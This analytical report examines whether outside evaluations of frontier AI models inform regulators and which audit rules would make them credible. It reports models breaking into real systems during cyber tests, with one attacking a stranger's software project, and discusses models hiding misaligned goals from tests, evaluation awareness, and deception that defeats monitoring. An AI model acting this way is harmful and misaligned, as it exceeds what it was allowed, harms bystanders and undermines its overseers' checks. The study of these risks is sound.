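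## What have outside tests changed so far?

No published study appears to have measured regulators' beliefs about a model's risk before and after an outside test, so the evidence on whether testing persuades them is indirect. It comes from how companies and officials responded to outsiders' published findings, and from a few cases in which an outsider checked a developer's own statement of risk. Outsiders have led developers to correct their reasoning several times, but have seldom changed a developer's overall estimate. Governments have hardly ever taken binding action on outsiders' findings.

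### What happens after an adverse finding?

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public responses to outside findings. They reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

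They classed a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard by the standards of frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. Companies can't easily object to those standards. They then used predefined criteria to pick out significant risks and looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly and attributed it explicitly.

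| | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 | 86% of significant findings |

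The main weakness of these figures is that they miss some fixes. A company might fix a fault quietly because describing the fix would help attackers, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault, and either would count as no response. If half of the 154 findings led to fixes of this kind, the share with a response would rise from 14% to 57%. The Belfer Center researchers therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently. But a regulator without inside access can't tell a quiet fix from no fix either, so a quiet fix does little to lower its estimate of the risk.

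Companies' own publications reveal little about what outside tests have changed. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail on their methods. By some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined.

The study also can't include unpublished findings. If a developer stopped an evaluator from publishing, the study would miss both the finding and any response to it, so 19% is not the rate at which outside tests find hazards. Officials may have taken only one binding action more because they lacked powers than because they had few doubts.

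### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, whose sabotage risk Anthropic described as very low but not negligible. This is the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, though one disagreement slightly reduced METR's confidence.

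METR read the unredacted report, an internal review of it and sample data from alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview by the time it published.

One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalized the model during training for writing down misaligned thoughts. Such penalties could teach a model to leave these thoughts out of its written reasoning, which Anthropic was using as evidence of what the model intended. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

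METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Anthropic again described the risk as very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. This time METR had the unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Its objections were more serious than in 2025. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

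One objection concerned a survey in which, Anthropic reported, none of 16 staff members believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the model's system card, however, three of them had first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were public, but someone who read only the risk report would have seen a unanimous result.

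METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore relied partly on evidence from after the release, which a regulator deciding before a release wouldn't have.

Both reviews went through drafts, and objections fell each time. In 2025, minor objections fell from 17 to 9 and significant ones from 6 to 3. In 2026, METR dropped 6 minor and 2 significant objections after Anthropic revised its report. Much of the improvement was in the argument, not the model. For instance, one of the significant objections METR dropped was that Anthropic should state more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

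Anthropic's February 2026 report on wider risks prompted similar changes. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again criticized the use of a survey and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote this version to account for amendments it expected Anthropic to make.

METR had its best access for its most recent review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.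 METR therefore left the overall risk estimate unchanged but judged the models to be closer to a danger that Anthropic had itself identified.

These verdicts are hard to translate into changes in a risk estimate, because both sides use words instead of probabilities. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardized risk claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

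The more often METR would endorse a report on a dangerous model, the less its agreement should reassure a regulator. Suppose a regulator sees a 40% chance that a model is dangerous, and METR would endorse 95% of reports on safe models and 60% of those on dangerous ones, because dangerous models can look safe in tests. METR's endorsement would then lower the regulator's estimate to 29.6%. If METR would endorse only 20% of reports on dangerous models, the estimate would fall to 12.3%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has the records needed to calculate real ones. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold probably makes its agreement on the overall risk stronger evidence, because it shows that METR is willing to contradict the company.

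### When the developer's own rating is high

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. That is the highest level in its framework, so an outside test could support the rating or cast doubt on it, but couldn't raise it.

One outside firm measured a sharp increase in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

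| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't reliably rank how difficult a challenge is for a model. The rise since Sol is consistent with OpenAI's rating, though the zeros in the last row leave some doubt about how far Astra's abilities extend.

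A regulator needed outside confirmation less here than in Anthropic's case. A developer that wants to release a model has an obvious reason to understate its danger and little reason to overstate it, although a "Critical" rating also advertises a very capable product. The regulator also needs to know whether the model has the adequate safeguards that OpenAI's framework calls for, which a test of Astra's capabilities can't show.

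### What testing turned up by accident

Some of the clearest changes followed accidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and AISI reported the July exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also described changes it made over the previous month. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

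Anthropic found one of these incidents, the fourth break-in, only because it was preparing for an outside review. In August, before METR had examined anything, staff were assembling transcripts to share with it when they came across a set that the company's first search had missed. The break-in was in that set.

### How did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Three years before the White House Accord, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The first was to have both insiders and outsiders red-team their models, focusing on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

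The study broke the commitments into 30 indicators, one of which was external red-teaming. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The average across all indicators was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

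Like the Belfer Center study, the scoring misses unpublished work, so a company that kept a promise without publishing anything scored zero. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. A score of 1 for external red-teaming also doesn't indicate how demanding the tests were. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

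In terms of the optional-testing game, signing required almost nothing of companies, so a signature was weak evidence of quality, and companies of very different quality signed. The timing was slightly better evidence, since companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, as one would expect if those with the most to show came forward first. However, the early signatories included most of the largest developers, which may have scored higher partly because they had more staff to write documents.

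### Who controls access, money and publication?

Most testing is still internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were the developers' own. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and developers fund some of the evaluators that help assess them.

METR did its 2026 pre-release assessments of Anthropic's models without payment, at least for the two Mythos models whose terms it disclosed. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still relied on the company for much of its evidence. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder ones. It judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

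METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, relying mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. An evaluator that passes on a developer's figures makes them more believable only if it could have caught false ones. In November, METR (2026) published observations on Mythos 5.2 made under a similar arrangement, and referred readers to a newer assessment for which it had seen much more internal information.

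The terms of publication have varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called the review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

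| Review | Anthropic's control over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| METR, March 2026 | Could redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| METR, September 2026 | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Could redact or veto | No redactions, but METR made minor changes after feedback |
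| METR, November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

A company's veto over publication matters even if every review people know about was published, because outsiders can't count the reviews it blocked. Anthropic had a veto over METR's review in March 2026, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have noticed and could have drawn their own conclusions.

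Evaluators have pressed for more independence. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want these evaluators to have full editorial control, to accept no payment that depends on their findings, and to be open about their access and terms. The signatories have an interest in better conditions for their own profession, but METR's disclosures suggest that evaluators have often lacked at least one of these conditions, editorial control.

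Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. An official who shares the critics' suspicion might think these evaluators raise alarms too readily, and so give their warnings less weight than their findings that a model passed.

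### Does the record fit the theory?

The exchanges between METR and Anthropic come closest to persuasion by evidence. The two sides began with different views, looked at much of the same material and ended with fewer disagreements. Anthropic rewrote parts of its reports, and METR withdrew some objections after private explanations. Fuller access in November also produced a finding that the company can't have welcomed, as one would expect from an informative test. But these exchanges changed the minds of the developer and the reviewer, while the validation theorem concerns the belief of a regulator, who still has to read the review and trust it.

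Selection fits other parts of the record, such as the large share of internal tests, the developer's power over publication and the better scores of early signatories. It also fits who took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside AI companies. The four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had all been among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments. They are also among the biggest developers, so size could explain this too.

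However, developers have disclosed some bad results. Some have rated a model of their own "Critical", reported break-ins by their own models or left METR's criticisms standing. They may be protecting a reputation for candor that makes their larger claims easier to believe. They may also have expected the news to come out anyway, particularly where a government institute or the owner of a hacked system already knew.

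The 154 significant findings without an adequate public response suggest that a bad result often has little effect on the developer. Persuasion and selection don't explain them. If the evidence had persuaded people and that had mattered, more of the findings should have led to visible action, and if developers had controlled what was published, many of the findings would never have appeared. In the optional-testing game, worried developers stay away because they fear the result. Where a bad result has no consequences, they have no need to stay away, so a regulator learns little from their willingness to take part.

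Accidents seem to have had more effect than most planned tests, possibly because nobody chose them. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. When a model passes a test, a regulator has to ask who picked the test and how many others the developer ran. But no developer would arrange for its model to break into a stranger's computer, so the regulator has no reason to discount such an event as a selected result.

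## Which rules make a commissioned report more believable?

The best-supported rule bars the company under review from choosing or paying its evaluator. Other rules deal with shopping for favorable reports, hidden tests, limited access for evaluators, low standards and insincere estimates. Nearly all the evidence comes from other industries, and some rules have hardly any evidence behind them.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

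An evaluator that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same incentive. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

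Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random to follow new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
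3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings best earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules overstated the share of compliant readings by 29 percentage points, and the new rules cut this overstatement by about 80%. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the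 reductions.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two sets of rules. The arrangement therefore made auditors more honest, and the result doesn't depend on better firms having joined the program.

By these figures, auditors turned about 65% of violations into passes under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. In the running example, suppose an evaluator did the same to alarms from the test that is right 90% of the time, and the regulator knew it:

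| Alarms the evaluator turns into passes | Regulator after a reported pass | Average estimate the developer expects of the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| 14% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| None | 6.9% | 17.9% |

Randomly reporting some alarms as passes makes the test noisier, so the validation theorem applies. A developer that sincerely believes the risk is 5% should want to give up its choice of evaluator, because a report from a compliant evaluator hardly changes the estimate of a regulator that knows how the market works.

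The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all four at once. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result, because doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs and the average fee rose by only 21,000. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

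These rules would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instruments. AI has few qualified evaluators, and they specialize, so random assignment might send experts on biological weapons to inspect a company's network security. A fund could assign evaluators at random within each specialty, but a developer could still win favor with all three or four candidates. Repeat tests would expose an evaluator that made up its results, but not a flawed test. If a model recognizes the test, two honest evaluators could get the same wrong answer.

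The main cost is the fund, which would need public money or a levy on developers. The remedy has also rarely been adopted. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

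### Can competition and reputation keep evaluators honest?

Supporters of private auditing often point to reputation as a check on auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an advocacy group's October 2026 article, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But a reputation for leniency also attracts customers, as it did in Gujarat, and credit ratings suggest that competition can make this worse.

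It is hard to prove that bond issuers shop for ratings, because an issuer with a high rating may be financially sound. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, addresses this by estimating which agencies are systematically generous to a given firm. New bonds are more likely to carry ratings from those agencies, especially bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delay less favorable ratings until after the sale. Both patterns are strongest for complex bonds, which are difficult to rate. Bonds with inflated ratings are more likely to default later, so the generous agencies weren't just better informed.

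Investors in Kronlund's study make some allowance for the bias by demanding higher interest on these bonds. An AI regulator could likewise give less weight to a report from a lenient evaluator, but it would need a long record of each evaluator's verdicts and their outcomes. That record would be harder to build for frontier AI, which has produced few disasters, than for bonds, where investors can learn from past defaults.

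Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that when Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Fees seem to be part of the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies rating the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

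One remedy is to require developers to disclose every evaluator they engage and to pay the fee before the work starts. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required upfront payment for ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These rules impose little burden, but unless evaluators are assigned at random, a developer can get around them by sounding out several informally and signing a contract only with the one that seems friendliest.

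### Does it help to register tests in advance?

Advance registration makes it harder to hide a bad result, because outsiders know the test took place. Most of the evidence comes from drug trials. A company that wants approval for a new drug in the United States has to report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can compare the FDA's files with the results published in journals.

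In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, companies published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published in a journal, and 11 of the other 14 were published in a form that suggested success. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did.

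Medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005, and Congress required it by law in 2007. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that companies reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. But the newer group had only 15 negative trials, and attitudes to secrecy were changing anyway, so registration may not explain all of the improvement.

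Two of those 15 trials show how a company can get around a rule that only requires publication. Each had failed on its own, but the company published them together, changed how the analysis handled patients who dropped out, and presented the combined result as a success. A register therefore needs to record the planned analysis as well as the existence of the test.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured the sponsor's influence more directly by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for. With other funding, Effexor won one of three trials. Across psychiatric drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

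Sponsors could produce this gap by designing favorable trials or by withholding unfavorable ones. Oostrom found little sign of favorable design, since dosage, length and patient characteristics explained about 4% of the gap, though with a wide margin of error. If companies ran four trials for every one that became public, unpublished trials would account for about 90% of the gap. The sponsor's advantage shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials, but Oostrom can't fully separate the effect of registration from that of other changes in the period. Another hint comes from *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023), which found that among drug trials companies had not registered in advance, the number of results jumps at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

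For an AI test, the register entry would list the model version, the tasks, the number of runs and the score that counts as a failure. A confident developer would gain a lot from this. As calculated earlier, a developer that puts the risk at 5% expects the regulator's estimate to end up at 6.1% if the results of five runs are published in full, but at 23.8% if the developer reports only a pass.

A developer could still rehearse the test in private and register it only if the rehearsal went well. This would do less harm than it seems, provided that the developer didn't train the model on the test, because the registered test would be a new run and its result would be disclosed whether good or bad. If the rehearsal went badly, the developer would refuse the registered test. The regulator would then have to judge what the refusal means, which is easier than guessing about tests it has never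 heard of.

Enforcement is the weak point. The FDA sees every trial because it can refuse to approve the drug, and no American agency has that power over an AI model. Even for drugs, Turner and colleagues note that companies had accumulated more than $5 billion in uncollected fines for breaking the reporting law.

### How much does an evaluator need to see?

An evaluator can't rule out much if it sees only what the developer shows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how far to trust a report.

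| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the areas they sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
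| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor tests one system through an external interface and mostly relies on the company's own statements for the rest. At level 2, the auditor also reads internal safety documents, interviews staff, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. At level 3, the auditor can examine every model and decision, and the funding must come from someone other than the company. Level 4 uses methods from arms control, including unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware. According to the proposal, level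 1 was the highest level reached in practice when it was published. It recommended level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies and described levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

The jump from level 1 to level 2 matters most for hidden results. A level 1 auditor couldn't tell whether a reported pass came from the only run or the best of five, but a level 2 auditor would have a fair chance of finding out.

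Deeper access also guards against reports that are true but misleading. An auditor might find the company's main product well controlled but never see an internal version with wider permissions, or the company might relax a filter a week after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and auditors should draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason.

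Developers' main objection is security, because an auditor with deep access can leak secrets and may also work for the company's rivals. Companies in other industries deal with this by having auditors work on site or on monitored computers. Technical methods can also let an outsider test an AI model without seeing its inner workings, but as of January, trials of one such method had covered only small systems not in commercial use. The price of an audit is not much of an objection for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

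Besides access, the rules need to set how good a result has to be. Somebody other than the seller has to set that standard, because under the minimum principle described earlier, sellers that choose their own tests tend to settle for low pass marks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American body that oversees company auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. It is hard to know what the standard should contain. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A fixed standard could turn an audit into a box-ticking exercise.

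### Can a rule reward honest estimates?

None of these rules makes a developer report the estimate it actually believes. A proper scoring rule is meant to do that. It penalizes a forecaster based on the stated probability and the outcome, and is designed so that the forecaster expects the smallest penalty when it states what it believes.

The best-known example squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a developer holds an estimate p and states s, its expected penalty is

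p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The developer can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when s equals p. A developer that believes the risk is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.27 if it reports 5%.

Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were just the size of the gap, this developer's expected penalty would be 0.42 for announcing 30%, 0.32 for 5% and 0.30 for 0%, so it would do best to claim that there was no danger.

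The penalty also has to be large relative to the benefits of sounding safe. Suppose that each percentage point off the stated estimate is worth $1 million to the developer, and that the largest possible penalty, for being certain and wrong, is $1 billion. The developer would then understate its estimate by 5 points. If it believed the risk was 30%, it would report 25%, and a regulator that knew both dollar amounts could add the 5 points back. But any developer that believed the risk was 5% or less would report 0%, so the regulator couldn't tell those developers' real estimates apart.

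Rare catastrophes fall in that range. A developer that believes the risk is 1% but announces 0.1% would expect to lose only $81,000 under the billion-dollar rule and gain $900,000 from the lower figure. Under another proper rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the developer gave the actual outcome, which is harsher on small understatements of small risks. Announcing 5% instead of 30% adds about 770 times as much to the expected penalty as announcing 0.1% instead of 1% under the squared rule, but only 23 times as much under the logarithmic rule.

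Neither rule can impose a large penalty until a catastrophe happens. If 100 releases each carry an independent 1% risk, there is a 37% chance that none causes a catastrophe, in which case a developer that reported 0.1% each time will score better than one that correctly reported 1%. If a catastrophe happens, the developer may be bankrupt and unable to pay. A developer that doesn't expect to pay after a catastrophe has a strong incentive to report a risk of 0%.

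Scoring forecasts of test results would be more practical. Before the 90% test, a developer that saw a 5% chance that its model was dangerous would forecast a 14% chance of an alarm, and one that saw a 30% chance would forecast 34%. The regulator could ask for this forecast in advance, score it within weeks and work backwards to the developer's estimate of the danger. Evaluation awareness would weaken this method, because a developer that expected its model to recognize the test and behave well could honestly forecast a pass while believing that the model was dangerous.

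### Which remedies do current schemes contain?

American states have moved faster than Congress. Transparency Coalition describes laws that three states enacted in 2026, some with its help. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publication. California passed two laws that work together. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered auditors from practicing. Virginia's HB 797 requires a state commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

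The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, and the Great American AI Act, which would rely on licensed verification organizations, is still a draft.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but the duties in the Act are binding, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to start enforcing them in August 2026. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own testing. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through this process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives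 developers less reason to help the field grow.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Compulsory yearly audits, access, publication |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Standards for auditors, registration of auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Study of licensing |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Licensed verification organizations |
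| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Federal oversight |
| EU code of practice | In use, optional to sign | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| White House Accord | Signed, not legally binding | External auditor that the company hires |

As described, the state laws cover who may audit, what auditors can see and what the public learns. They leave out the remedy from Gujarat and, like the European code and the Accord, let the company choose its evaluator. A license shows that an auditor is competent, but it doesn't remove the auditor's reason to please the client, and the auditors in Gujarat were licensed too.

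### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The argument for making testing compulsory is that it stops developers with the most worrying models from opting out. In the earlier example with a 20-point fee, compulsory testing would raise the share of dangerous models that a perfect test catches from 36% to 100%, and the regulator would no longer have to interpret refusals.

Opponents worry that a compulsory test would be weak, since every company subject to it would have a reason to lobby for an easier standard. In the same example, a compulsory test would have to be right about 93% of the time to leave the regulator as well informed as the perfect voluntary test does. If lobbying reduced its accuracy to 80%, the regulator would know less than under the voluntary test, but 80% of dangerous models would set off an alarm, instead of 36%. The weak compulsory test is therefore worse for a regulator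 that can act on a company's refusal to be tested and better for one that can act only on an alarm, which is closer to the American position.

Gujarat's old audit system was compulsory, but most of its reports were still worthless. In each year of the experiment, between a quarter and a little over a third of the plants filed no audit, though some had closed or said the rule didn't apply to them. The regulator considered the reports it did receive unreliable, so it gave them only a perfunctory review. Industry then went to court to have the requirement thrown out, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the audits. The requirement guaranteed auditors steady business, but it gave plants no reason to hire honest ones.

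Official recognition can also make evaluators complacent. In 1975 the SEC gave selected credit rating agencies a privileged role in its regulations, which made it harder for others to enter the market. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* finds that firms given the lowest investment-grade rating after the change were 19% more likely to fall later into the speculative grades than firms given the same rating before it. Other changes between the two periods may explain part of the difference, such as the agencies' move in the 1970s towards charging issuers instead of investors. States that plan to license a small number of AI auditors still have reason to be cautious, particularly if developers will be paying them.

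Delay is a more immediate concern, because a level 2 audit takes months and Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos 5 model between June and November 2026. Requiring a full audit before each release would delay useful products and safety fixes for customers, but without that requirement the report might describe a model the company had already replaced. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests matching the schedule to what auditors are checking, with a deep review of the company's management and security once or twice a year, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring in between. A law could then require the company to be under audit without holding up every release.

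If a rule applies only to public releases, a developer can also avoid it by using the model only internally. Some of the risks, such as theft of the model or sabotage of the developer's own research, don't depend on a release.

Governments can also increase participation without a general mandate. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that they require frontier companies selling to them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for audits. These measures act like the penalty for refusal in the optional-testing game, but they would have little effect on a company that doesn't need government contracts.

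Most objections to mandatory audits apply to those in which the developer picks and pays the evaluator. Illinois already requires audits. It could follow Gujarat by collecting the fees itself, choosing auditors at random and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests.
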